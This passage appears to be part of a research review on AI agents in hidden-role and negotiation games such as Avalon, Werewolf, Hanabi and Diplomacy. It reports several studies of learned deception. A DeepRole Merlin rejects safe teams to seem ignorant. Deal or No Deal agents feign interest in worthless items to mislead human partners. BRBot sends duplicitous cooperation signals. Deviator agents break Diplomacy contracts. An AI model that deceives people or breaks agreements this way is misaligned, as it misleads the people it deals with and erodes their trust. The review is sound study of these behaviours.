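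All 60 deals start out equally likely. After each public event, DeepRole multiplies the probability of each deal by the probability that the players would have acted as they did under that deal. For example, if evil players would usually approve a certain team and good players would usually reject it, a player who approves it becomes more likely to be evil. DeepRole then removes any deal that contradicts the facts. If players 1 and 2 go on a mission together and it fails, at least one of them must be evil, which eliminates 18 of the 60 deals. The first calculation alone would not eliminate them, because it treats each player separately and assumes that each good player passed the mission.

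DeepRole chooses its actions using counterfactual regret minimization, a method developed earlier for poker. It simulates the coming play over and over, with all five players following their current strategies. After each pass, it calculates how much better or worse each option would have done than the current strategy. It adds up these differences to get a "regret" for each option, and in the next pass the players choose options in proportion to their regrets, ignoring negative ones. If approving a team has a regret of 6 and rejecting it has a regret of 3, a player approves it two times in three. DeepRole plays the average of the strategies from many passes. In a two-player game with opposed interests, this average approaches an equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to do so with five players.

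DeepRole can't simulate whole games because Avalon is too large, with at least 10^56 situations a player could be in. It looks ahead only to the next team proposal, where one of 45 neural networks estimates each side's chances. Serrino and colleagues trained the networks for the end of the game first and worked backward, so that each network could build on the ones for later stages. The training used no human games.

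The researchers then let DeepRole play on ProAvalon.com, a website where people play Avalon. The human players could chat as usual, but DeepRole neither sent nor read messages. The table shows how often a fifth player's team won, depending on who the fifth player was and which players they joined.

| Fifth player | Games | Overall | When good | When evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole, joining four people | 80 | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
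| A person, joining four people | 1,675 | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| DeepRole, joining four DeepRole agents | 7,500 | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| A person, joining four DeepRole agents | 1,451 | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% |

People did clearly worse than DeepRole when they joined four DeepRole agents. The results when DeepRole joined four people are less certain because it played only 80 of those games. Its overall lead of 12 points is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real, but its leads in the separate roles could easily be due to chance. The people also knew which player was the program, and may have excused a silence that would have looked suspicious in a person.

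An agent can therefore do well in Avalon without joining the conversation, including on the evil side. But when DeepRole played on the evil side in games with four people, its partner was a person who could chat and lie for both of them, so those games don't show that evil can win without anyone talking. Games between five DeepRole agents are better evidence, since no agent sent a message and evil won 65.6 percent of the time.

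Good won the remaining 34.4 percent of those games. Carminati and colleagues calculated that good could win 66.7 percent of five-player games with Merlin if everyone played perfectly and could send private messages. The lack of communication may explain part of this difference, but nobody knows how close DeepRole comes to perfect play as good or evil.

### Did Merlin pretend to be ignorant?

DeepRole's most convincing deception came from an agent on the good side. In one game, a human player who recorded and commented on his play had worked out who the evil players were, but DeepRole agents on his own side kept rejecting teams that he knew were safe. One of them turned out to be Merlin, who had known the evil players from the start. Serrino and colleagues write that Merlin rejected the teams on purpose "to seem ignorant."

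This is an observer's reading of a single game, but the algorithm gives some reason to believe it. DeepRole calculates the value of a vote from its effect on who wins. The Assassin can easily identify a Merlin who approves every safe team, so rejecting some of them can have a higher calculated value. In another recorded game, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed teams with no evil players, and the DeepRole Assassin correctly guessed who he was. One could test this explanation by removing the Assassin's guess from the rules and solving the game again. If Merlin then stopped rejecting safe teams, he had probably been rejecting them to hide his knowledge.

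DeepRole's probabilities also show when it was wrong about who was evil. When it was the only program in a game and played on the good side, it usually settled quickly on the true evil team if three missions succeeded. If three missions failed, it had often not identified that team. Evil players may have caused these errors by acting innocently, but good players could also have caused them by making strange choices. Serrino and colleagues didn't separate the two causes.

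### Symbols that start without a meaning

In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) gave agents a communication channel that they had to learn how to use. Their basic Werewolf game has six villagers and three werewolves, with no Seer or Doctor. Before voting, players can send a signal, a row of symbols with no assigned meaning. The researchers varied the length of the row and the number of values each symbol could take. Only the villagers learned, while the werewolves followed a fixed script.

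The table shows how often the villagers won after training.

| Signal | 9 players | 21 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 42% |
| One symbol with two values | 19% | 25% |
| One symbol with as many values as players | 21% | 72% |
| As many symbols as players, with two values each | 45% | 94% |
| As many symbols as players, with as many values as players | 19% | 61% |

A larger channel wasn't always better. With 21 players, the villagers' best win rate was 98 percent, using nine two-valued symbols. A single two-valued symbol did worse than no signal, which Brandizzi and colleagues attribute to the agents getting stuck on a poor strategy early in training. They don't know why two values usually worked better than many. In a game with 14 villagers and two werewolves, training helped much more than the signal did. Untrained villagers won 56.9 percent of the time. Training without a signal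 raised this to 90.2 percent, and adding a single two-valued symbol raised it to 98.4 percent.

These gains were possible because the werewolves were far from perfect. According to the theory of Mafia, villagers who have no detective and face perfect opponents can't do better than voting at random, which wins the nine-player game only 3.1 percent of the time. In the nine-player results above, the werewolves voted for villagers at random and never for each other, and they couldn't adapt when the villagers caught on. Under another script, a werewolf sometimes took revenge on a villager who had voted against a werewolf. This made the werewolves easier to identify, and villagers with a single two-valued symbol won 40 percent of the time.

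The villagers may also have learned something like the secret password that Carminati and colleagues describe, since scripted werewolves have to fix their strategy first. This is unconfirmed because Brandizzi and colleagues left decoding the signals to later work. In the nine-player games in the table, the share of players voting for the same target stayed at 46 or 47 percent with or without a signal, although Brandizzi and colleagues describe the gains as better coordination. The villagers seem to have chosen better targets without agreeing more often. Since the werewolves neither learned nor lied, the experiment doesn't test learned deception.

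In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two learning agents with conflicting interests divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Neither knows what the items are worth to the other. They take turns making proposals, and if one agent accepts, the other is bound by its last proposal. On each turn, an agent can also send a non-binding message of up to six symbols from a set of 11. Each negotiation has a random limit of four to ten turns, and both agents get nothing if they don't reach a deal by then.

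Selfish agents, which received only their own score, learned to compromise when they could see each other's proposals. But they made no apparent use of the symbols and mostly repeated a single one. With only the symbols, two selfish agents reached 75 percent of the best possible joint score, against 77 percent with no communication. Cao and colleagues also trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from their messages. It was right 21 percent of the time for the first agent and 25 percent for the second, when chance would give 20 percent.

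Other agents were prosocial, meaning that each received the sum of both scores. They reached 99 percent with the symbols and 95 percent without communication. The network could now predict the second agent's values 81 percent of the time, but still did little better than chance for the first. The second agent was reporting its values, and the first was using them to find the best division.

Nothing stopped the selfish agents from using the symbols to lie except that the symbols had no meaning. They had settled into something like a babbling equilibrium. Cao and colleagues see this as consistent with Crawford and Sobel, but that theory allows for vague messages when interests differ only a little, and two bargainers who value different items can gain a lot by sharing some information. The failure may therefore have as much to do with learning as with incentives. Cao and colleagues suspect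 it mattered that the agents had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a partner who had misled them. However, when negotiations could always run for ten turns, selfish agents reached 74 percent with the symbols and only 23 percent without any channel, although it is unclear what the symbols contributed.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), mentions a 2019 study that also found self-interested agents failing to benefit from plain cheap talk. One possible remedy it describes is to reward an agent when its messages change what others do. This encourages agents to use the channel, but deceptive messages can earn the reward too.

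### Feigned interest in English

Agents that start with a human language don't have to invent a code. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. The researchers then trained some of them further with reinforcement learning, keeping the partner fixed because the agents drifted away from English when both sides learned. Some agents also planned ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the best expected result.

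Lewis and colleagues report that their agents learned to deceive people without anyone designing them to. In "numerous cases," an agent showed interest in an item it did not value and later gave the item up as if making a concession. In their example, the agent valued only the two hats. It offered its human partner the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and got them. It scored a perfect ten, and the person scored six.

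The agent never said that it wanted the books, so this is closer to a bluff than to a lie. It may not even be a bluff, because an agent that opens every negotiation by asking for nearly everything would have made the same offer without planning to give the books up later. Lewis and colleagues don't say how many cases they found or how often such an opening improved the result. One could check whether agents ask for worthless items more often when doing so helps them win the valuable ones.

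The same agents had another misleading habit: they sometimes began a message by agreeing to a deal and then made a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues treat this as a language error. In the human conversations, words of agreement usually came at the end, so the agents may have learned that agreeing makes the partner accept. People found these messages frustrating. The agents that combined reinforcement learning with planning reached a deal with people only 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for agents that only imitated people.

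### What appeared without language, and what observers inferred

The Crewmates' votes and DeepRole's results show directly that learning agents without language can identify hidden enemies from behavior and can win while hiding their own role. This finding doesn't depend on what the agents intended. The evidence for deception is weaker because it rests on observers' accounts of an Impostor shifting the blame and a Merlin feigning ignorance. The Merlin case is stronger, since DeepRole computes its strategy from rules under which revealing Merlin can lose the game.

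In Hidden Agenda, Avalon and Werewolf, players are assigned to teams, so they have to find their allies but can't choose them. The Crewmate pairs came closest to a voluntary alliance, but the partners won or lost together and neither could gain by betraying the other, so these experiments can't show whether silent agents would betray an ally. Diplomacy without messages is a better test because players choose their own partners and only one player can take a majority of the supply centers.

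## What does Hanabi show about communication through a narrow channel?

Cao and colleagues' selfish agents ignored each other's symbols, perhaps because they had good reason not to trust them or because they never learned what the symbols meant. Hanabi removes the reason for distrust, since its players share one score and the rules require every hint to be true. If a hint still goes wrong, the players had trouble understanding it.

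Hanabi's channel is very narrow. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team has 25 cards to play, each with a color and a number, so players can't tell each other everything. To do well, they have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Unlike cheap talk, each hint also uses up a token and a turn.

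### One hint, two readings

Suppose Nora and Omar are playing, only the blue 1 is on the table, and nobody has discarded. Omar's five cards, from newest to oldest, are a red 4, a yellow 3, a blue 2, a green 4 and a white 3. Nora, who has no blue cards, spends a token to tell him that his third card is blue.

From the hint's literal content, Omar learns only that his third card is blue and the other four aren't. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. One blue 1 has been played, so his card could be any of the other nine blue cards, and only the two blue 2s are playable. On that information alone, he has a two in nine chance of playing the card successfully.

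But suppose they share a convention that a hint about a single card means "play this card." Omar plays the blue 2. Nora has used one token to tell him the color and, in effect, the number. He might work this out even without a convention, by asking why Nora would use a scarce token on a card he couldn't play. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners reason this way in their first game.

Now suppose Omar learned the game with someone else, and for the two of them "blue" meant "play your second card." He plays the yellow 3. No yellow cards are on the table, so the team loses one of its three lives and one of the two yellow 3s, even though Nora's hint was true and both players wanted it to work.

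Agents that learn to play Hanabi can develop odd codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted one particular color to mean "discard your first card," while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card."

Experienced human players also use hints that create false beliefs. In a move called the finesse, Nora tells a third player, Priya, that she holds a 2. The card is the red 2, which isn't playable yet, but Priya will probably take it for the white 2, which is playable. Omar, who plays before Priya, can see that it is the red 2. Since the hint would otherwise lead Priya into a mistake, he infers that he has the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, which makes Priya's red 2 playable too. Nora has briefly misled Priya, but this isn't deception in the sense that matters in Werewolf,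 because Priya gains as much as Nora does.

### Four pieces of advice in one hint

HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, conveys far more with each hint. Each player has four cards and can play or discard any of them, so there are eight possible pieces of advice, which HatBot numbers from 0 to 7. It works out the best advice for each of its four partners, adds up the numbers, and takes the remainder after dividing by eight. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a player can hint a color or a number to any of four partners. The remainder determines which kind HatBot gives.

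For example, suppose the advice for the four partners is 3, 5, 0 and 6. The sum is 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives the sixth kind of hint. The first partner sees the other three hands and works out that their advice is 5, 0 and 6, which add up to 11. The first partner's own advice must be 3, because that is the only number from 0 to 7 that leaves a remainder of 6 when added to 11 and divided by 8. The other three partners work out their advice the same way.

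With this code, HatBot averages 22.56 points out of 25 in Bard and colleagues' tests. WTFWThat, a program that uses a similar code to describe the cards themselves, averages 24.89 with five players and gets a perfect score in 91.5 percent of games. Each program assumes that every player knows its code. A newcomer would learn only the literal content of each hint, which the code makes almost irrelevant.

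### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a challenge for learning agents and released free software for it. The two goals are to play well in self-play and to play well with unknown partners. One of their agents trained for 20 billion steps and averaged 22.73 points in two-player self-play, but only 16.80 with five players.

They then paired ten such agents that had trained separately. Each scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply when the agents played with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any of the others. One agent used color hints to show that a partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colors to show which card to play. They also tried pairing the learning agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program. SmartBot was written on the assumption that nobody would make certain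 moves, and it crashed when the learning agents made them.

The scoring rule makes these failures look more extreme. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules, under which a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Many other researchers let the team keep its points, so a team that fails after laying 15 cards scores 15. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Hu and colleagues measured the same gap for SAD, then the leading learning method for Hanabi. They trained 12 agents, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

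### How Other-Play removes arbitrary codes

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers gives both players 1 point, and matching on the tenth gives both 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine 1-point levers and score 1. But separately trained agents settle on different ones, and strangers who choose among the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would score 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both single out without having met.

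Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. Hanabi's colors are interchangeable, so each agent gets its own random shuffle of the color names in every training game.

If Nora and Omar trained this way, Nora's blue hint might reach Omar as green in one game and white in the next. The rule "blue means play your second card" would fail most of the time, so training would discourage it. The rule "play the card the hint points to" would work whatever the colors are called.

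Other-Play raised SAD's average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. Having the agents also predict whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or neither was simpler and raised the score slightly more, to 17.65, without any relabeling. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

Some private codes still work however the colors are relabeled. One Other-Play agent, for example, used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card." Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) identify the general problem in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Several incompatible strategies can be equally good by Other-Play's measure, and Other-Play has no consistent way to choose among them. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that it solves the problem as they formally define it, but they also point out that this kind of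 research is trying to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 people from a board game club play one game with each of two agents. With an Other-Play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 percent of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 percent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so doing well with near-copies was a poor guide to doing well with people.

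### Newer agents and human partners

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, studies agents that learn from recorded games and pick up the conventions in them, which the thesis calls convention lock-in. The recordings came from separately trained agents at two skill levels. The stronger agents were no easier to play with. They averaged 22.96 in self-play but only 1.78 with each other, while the weaker ones averaged 17.92 and 3.20.

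Mirakhor's method, BEACON, groups the recorded games by style of play and trains a specialist agent on each group. It then trains one agent to respond well to all the specialists. Finally, this agent plays new games, repeatedly guessing the hidden cards and simulating how different specialists would continue. This exposes it to several conventions without a real partner for each.

The table gives Mirakhor's average two-player scores. Off-Belief Learning (OBL) trains agents to interpret a partner's moves under a fixed assumption about how partners behave, so that separate training runs arrive at the same strategy.

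| Method | Self-play | Same method, trained separately | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.15 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 11.84 |
| OBL | 24.10 | 23.76 | 4.44 |
| BEACON, from expert recordings | 24.21 | 24.18 | 13.47 |

BEACON agents score almost as well with separately trained BEACON agents as they do with themselves, but they score more than ten points lower with agents trained by other methods. In those mixed pairings, BEACON's lead over Other-Play is within the margin of error. BEACON needed 3.2 billion training steps, compared with 24.5 billion for OBL, although BEACON's figure doesn't include training the agents that produced the recordings.

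In Mirakhor's study with 30 people who didn't know Hanabi, the average scores were 17.48 with BEACON, 17.02 with OBL and 2.14 with SAD. The difference between BEACON and OBL could easily be due to chance. OBL scored only 4.44 with other agents, which suggests that a cross-play score depends as much on the partners as on the agent. One likely reason for the gap is that some of those agents use private codes that no outsider could read, while human beginners mostly give hints that mean what they appear to mean.

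In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer a standard set of humanlike partners. They trained programs to imitate more than 100,000 games from a website whose players share many conventions, then improved the programs by self-play while keeping their style close to the human one. In two-player games with these partners, OBL averaged 21.04 points without seeing any human games. Other-Play averaged 13.91, and an ordinary self-play agent averaged 10.16. The partners are still programs, and they represent one community of experienced players.

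### Language models as Hanabi partners

Training gives a language model a human language and probably some knowledge of how people play Hanabi, but in the game it can still send only hints. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no special training for Hanabi. With two players, it averaged 5.43 points, which rose to 9.91 when the prompt described the human players' conventions. The written explanation therefore helped, and a code learned only from rewards comes with no such explanation. But the median score was zero both with and without the description, so at least half the games ended with all three lives lost. With three players, the model averaged 14.38 without the description and 14.62 with it, slightly ahead of the other methods tested, which didn't include OBL. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

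*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models, each playing Hanabi with copies of itself, in ten games at each team size from two to five players. The best models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and the best specialist programs score more than 23. Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others scored below 10. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

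Scores depended considerably on the harness. In one version, the software listed what each card could still be, and the prompt included strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. In another, the models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn. All four models tested both ways scored lower in the second version, with drops ranging from 1.2 points for o3 to about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of what looks like poor communication is therefore a failure to keep track of information.

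Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams. Teams made up entirely of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and teams made up entirely of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and one or more o4-minis scored in between. Their scores did not collapse, as often happens when agents trained by self-play are mixed. Language models may have fewer conflicting private conventions because they learned from much of the same human writing. But the mixed teams used only one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

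In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points with a copy of itself in Ramesh and colleagues' study and 5.43 with the humanlike partners in Dizdarević and colleagues' study. The first study let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, while the second gave them zero, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the unfamiliar partner.

### What a game without enemies leaves out

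Hanabi shows that agents can convey a lot of meaning through a small channel, but that the codes they invent often fail with new partners, even when everyone wants to cooperate. In games where interests conflict, this failure can look like mistrust. Agents that trained separately may fail to cooperate through structured messages simply because they have different codes. The vote signals in Hidden Agenda, for example, may make sense only to agents that trained together.

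Hanabi's rules forbid false hints, so the game can't show whether agents would lie or believe a liar. All the players are on one team, so it also can't show how agents choose allies or when they would betray one. Hanabi also has no eavesdroppers. A private code is a handicap when a Hanabi player meets a new partner, but it could help a coalition in Avalon coordinate in front of its enemies.

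## How far do Diplomacy agents get with silence or fixed contracts?

Unlike Hanabi players, who can send hints and have no reason to mislead each other, players in no-press Diplomacy can't send messages and can gain by turning on a neighbor. They still need each other, because two units can take a province that one can't. Researchers first built agents that play in silence and later let some of them make contracts. Comparing the two gives a fairly direct measure of how much even very limited negotiation helps.

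### How players cooperate through orders

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, explain the basic mechanism with a fight over Burgundy. France orders an army there from Paris and Germany orders one from Munich, but all units are equally strong, so neither gets in. If a second French army, in Marseilles, supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But Italy can help Germany stop this, without either of them sending a message, by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont, because a unit under attack can't give support.

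If the army in Marseilles were Italian, it could support France's move in the same way. But Italy's order would have to name the exact move, and the support would do nothing if France ordered something else that turn. Silent partners therefore have to guess each other's plans.

Orders can also serve as messages, and *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives several examples. A player can declare war by moving units into threatening positions, or propose an alliance by supporting someone. Some versions of the game accept impossible orders, which have no effect on the board. In those versions, Russia can suggest that France attack England by ordering its army in St. Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, which is far out of the army's reach.

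To measure cooperation, Paquette and colleagues count how many support orders go to another player's unit. They call such an order effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it. The table shows both figures for games between people and games between copies of their agent, DipNet.

| Games | Supports given to another player | Share of those that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
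| People, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitating people | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet, after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

People supported each other about equally often with and without private messages, but their support was three times as likely to be effective when they could talk. This may be because talking lets players coordinate their orders. However, some of the "ineffective" orders in silent games may have been signals. Supporting a neighbor's unit that nobody attacks changes nothing on the board, but it may earn the neighbor's goodwill. The comparison also covers different games, probably with different players, so it doesn't isolate the effect of talking.

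### From imitating people to beating the imitation

DipNet is a neural network that Paquette and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 games to predict people's orders. It takes as input the current board and the orders from the last round of moves, including who supported whom. Playing alone against six copies of Albert, the best earlier program, it won 28.9 percent of games, twice the one in seven expected if all players were equally strong. Albert used hand-written rules to build alliances and trust without messages.

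Two features of DipNet limit what it can show about silent alliances. It has no record of anything before the last round of moves, so it can't respond to an older betrayal unless the damage is still visible on the board. Also, about two thirds of its training games came from people who could exchange messages. The data left out the messages but kept the moves those people had agreed on, so DipNet learned partly from negotiated play even though it plays in silence.

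Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further by reinforcement learning in self-play. This made it no stronger overall by their rating. It supported other players more often, but its support was only about half as effective. The researchers see this as a known weakness of simple reinforcement learning, which often fails to find cooperative strategies when interests conflict.

Anthony and colleagues got better results by training agents to find a best response, the action that does best against what the other players are likely to do. The game is too large to compute an exact best response, so their agent approximates one. Each turn during training, it draws 16 candidate sets of orders and two samples of what the other six players might do. A separate network estimates the agent's chances in each resulting position, and the agent picks the candidate with the highest average. The researchers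 then train the network that chooses orders to imitate these improved choices and repeat the process, starting from a network that imitates people.

Their strongest agent responds to a mixture of its own past versions, so that it doesn't just learn to beat the latest one. A win counts as 1, and survivors split the point if the game runs out of time. Alone against six DipNets, the agent scored 19.4 percent, while a single DipNet scored 0.8 percent against six copies of the agent. The agents still had large weaknesses. When Anthony and colleagues searched for strategies specifically to beat them, the best ones won 48 percent of the time against six copies.

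In self-play, the trained agents were also much less likely than the imitators to support another player's defense and much more likely to support another player's attack. Neighbors were at peace less often, but whether two players were fighting in one round predicted whether they would fight in the next about as well as it did among the imitators. Lasting alliances against shared enemies could explain this, but so could geography, since two players with more attractive targets elsewhere would leave each other alone without being allied.

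### Why Diplodocus stays close to human play

Self-play causes the same trouble in Diplomacy as in Hanabi. An earlier agent, DORA, learned no-press Diplomacy without any human games. It did very well with copies of itself and badly with six humanlike agents. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that people use only a few of the many possible conventions for cooperating. Starting from a network that imitates people helps, but the agents still drift away from human play during training.

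Their own agent, Diplodocus, pays a penalty for drifting. When it plans, it tries to maximize

expected score − λ × D(π, τ),

where π is the agent's strategy, τ is a network that imitates people, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. After enough rounds of calculation, the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where τ is how often people would choose it and Q is its expected score.

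For example, suppose people choose a cautious order 80 percent of the time and a bold one 20 percent of the time, and the bold order's expected score is 0.05 higher. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses the bold order 29 percent of the time. With λ at 0.01, it does so 97 percent of the time. As λ shrinks, the agent moves from near-human play towards the highest-scoring play, and human habits come to matter mainly when orders score about equally.

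Diplodocus assumes that the other players have values of λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1, so it expects some to play much like the imitation and others to play more skillfully. After the opening turn, it chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. This leaves it fairly free to choose the orders that score best, but it calculates those scores against people rather than copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, with different penalty strengths during training.

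### The tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games against 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour, which gave them less reason to collude. Each game was worth one point, so an average player would score about 14 percent. If nobody won outright, players split the point in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers they held.

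The table gives results for the four agents and the highest-ranked human. BRBot learned to play as well as possible against a model that imitates human players.

| Player | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
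| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games, including the agents. First place is only weak evidence of greater skill, because a lead of 19 Elo points would give an expected score of only about 53 percent in a two-player game, and the margins in the table are single standard errors. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even clearly better than BRBot. It is safer to conclude that Diplodocus plays at about expert level, and that DORA, which was trained without human games, does much worse with people.

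In a separate test against a mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent, and Anthony and colleagues' strongest agent scored 9 percent.

### Can a support order mislead?

Because scores don't show whether an agent won through alliances or tactics alone, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they agreed on little else. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was very strong and good or fairly good at cooperating, while the third called it very weak. One expert thought Diplodocus-High made little effort to cooperate and simply fought on when attacked. That style works for many good players in silent games, but the expert thought it would fail once players could talk.

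The comments on BRBot are the most relevant to deception. One expert said it constantly signaled to every other player that it wanted to work with them, but attacked whenever it saw an opening. The expert found this "a little duplicitous" and pointed out that a signal sent to everyone carries no information. If a neighbor had believed one of these signals and left a border open, BRBot would have misled it without sending a message.

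But BRBot probably didn't plan this. The agents in the tournament look one turn ahead and recalculate everything on the next. Such an agent can support a neighbor in spring because the order scores well and attack the same neighbor in fall for the same reason. The same expert saw a milder version in Diplodocus-Low, which seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes threw away the goodwill it had just built. Researchers could test whether support orders work as bait by checking whether an agent supports a player more often when it is about to attack that player, and whether the support makes the victim defend less.

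### Contracts between two players

Kramár and colleagues took agents trained with Anthony and colleagues' method and let them negotiate contracts. These contracts are simpler than the fixed messages that Diplomacy programs have long exchanged in a language called DAIDE. Each contract covers two players for one turn. Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of everything players 1 and 2 could legally order that turn. A contract is a pair of smaller sets, (R₁, R₂), to which the players agree to limit their orders. Player 1 breaks it by ordering something that is in A₁ but not in R₁.

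The researchers tested two ways of reaching a deal. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace, which bars both players from moving into a province the other occupies, entering or staying in a supply center the other owns, or helping anyone else do so. Each player tells each of the others whether it wants peace, and a pair has a contract only if both say yes. A player can be at peace with several others at once.

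To decide whether to propose peace to another player, an agent simulates the coming turn many times, drawing everyone's orders from the trained network and estimating its chance of winning from each resulting position. It then repeats the simulation, replacing any orders from either of the two players that would break the peace. If its average chance of winning goes up, it proposes peace.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists the exact orders for every unit of both players. Each agent first offers one contract to each of the others. It then chooses a single contract from those it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both players choose it. A greedy offer is likely to fail because the other player has up to five other partners to choose from.

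### How an agent picks a fair deal

Agents compare these contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that picks the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains. If d₁ and d₂ are the players' chances of winning with the deal and n₁ and n₂ are their chances without it, the rule maximizes

(d₁ − n₁) × (d₂ − n₂).

Suppose two players each have a 0.10 chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise both chances to 0.14, and another would raise the first player's to 0.16 and the second's to 0.12. Both contracts give the same total, but the product of the players' gains is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 under the first and only 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012 under the second. The rule therefore picks the equal split, which the second player is also more likely to accept.

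A player with other options can expect more from a deal. If the second player could get 0.13 by dealing with someone else, the equal split would score only 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. A contract giving the first player 0.12 and the second 0.16 would score higher, at 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006. Kramár and colleagues' agents estimate these alternatives by repeatedly simulating which deals all the other pairs would make and updating every player's no-deal value.

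The agents can't examine every possible contract because the number of contracts grows with the square of the number of legal actions. Instead, each agent samples many sets of orders for itself and its partner, keeps those that look good for the pair, and scores combinations of them.

### How much were contracts worth?

In the first experiments, every agent kept its contracts. Kramár and colleagues tested games with one to six negotiators among the seven players and silent agents in the remaining seats, running 10,000 games for each mix. Both kinds of agent used the same trained network, so only the negotiation differed. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 56 percent more often with peace contracts alone. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

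These ratios reflect the disadvantage of being left out as much as the benefit of negotiating. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent agent, and every game has a winner, each negotiator wins about 16 percent of games and the silent agent about 6 percent, compared with an even share of 14 percent. Diplomacy has only one winner, so if all seven players negotiated, they couldn't all win more often.

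Exact joint orders were probably worth more than peace because they let two players time an attack together, which is hardest to do in silence. Peace only frees units that would otherwise guard a border. Kramár and colleagues add that a different kind of contract might have made Mutual Proposal stronger. The silent agents were also far from the best available, judging by how Anthony and colleagues' strongest agent compared with Diplodocus. An agent better at reading its neighbors' intentions might lose less by staying silent.

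### What happens when agents can break contracts?

In real Diplomacy, nobody enforces promises, so Kramár and colleagues added agents that negotiate exactly like the others but may break their contracts. A Simple Deviator signs a contract, then plays as if it didn't exist. A Conditional Deviator works out its best orders assuming its partner will keep the contract, and breaks the contract if doing so scores higher than keeping it.

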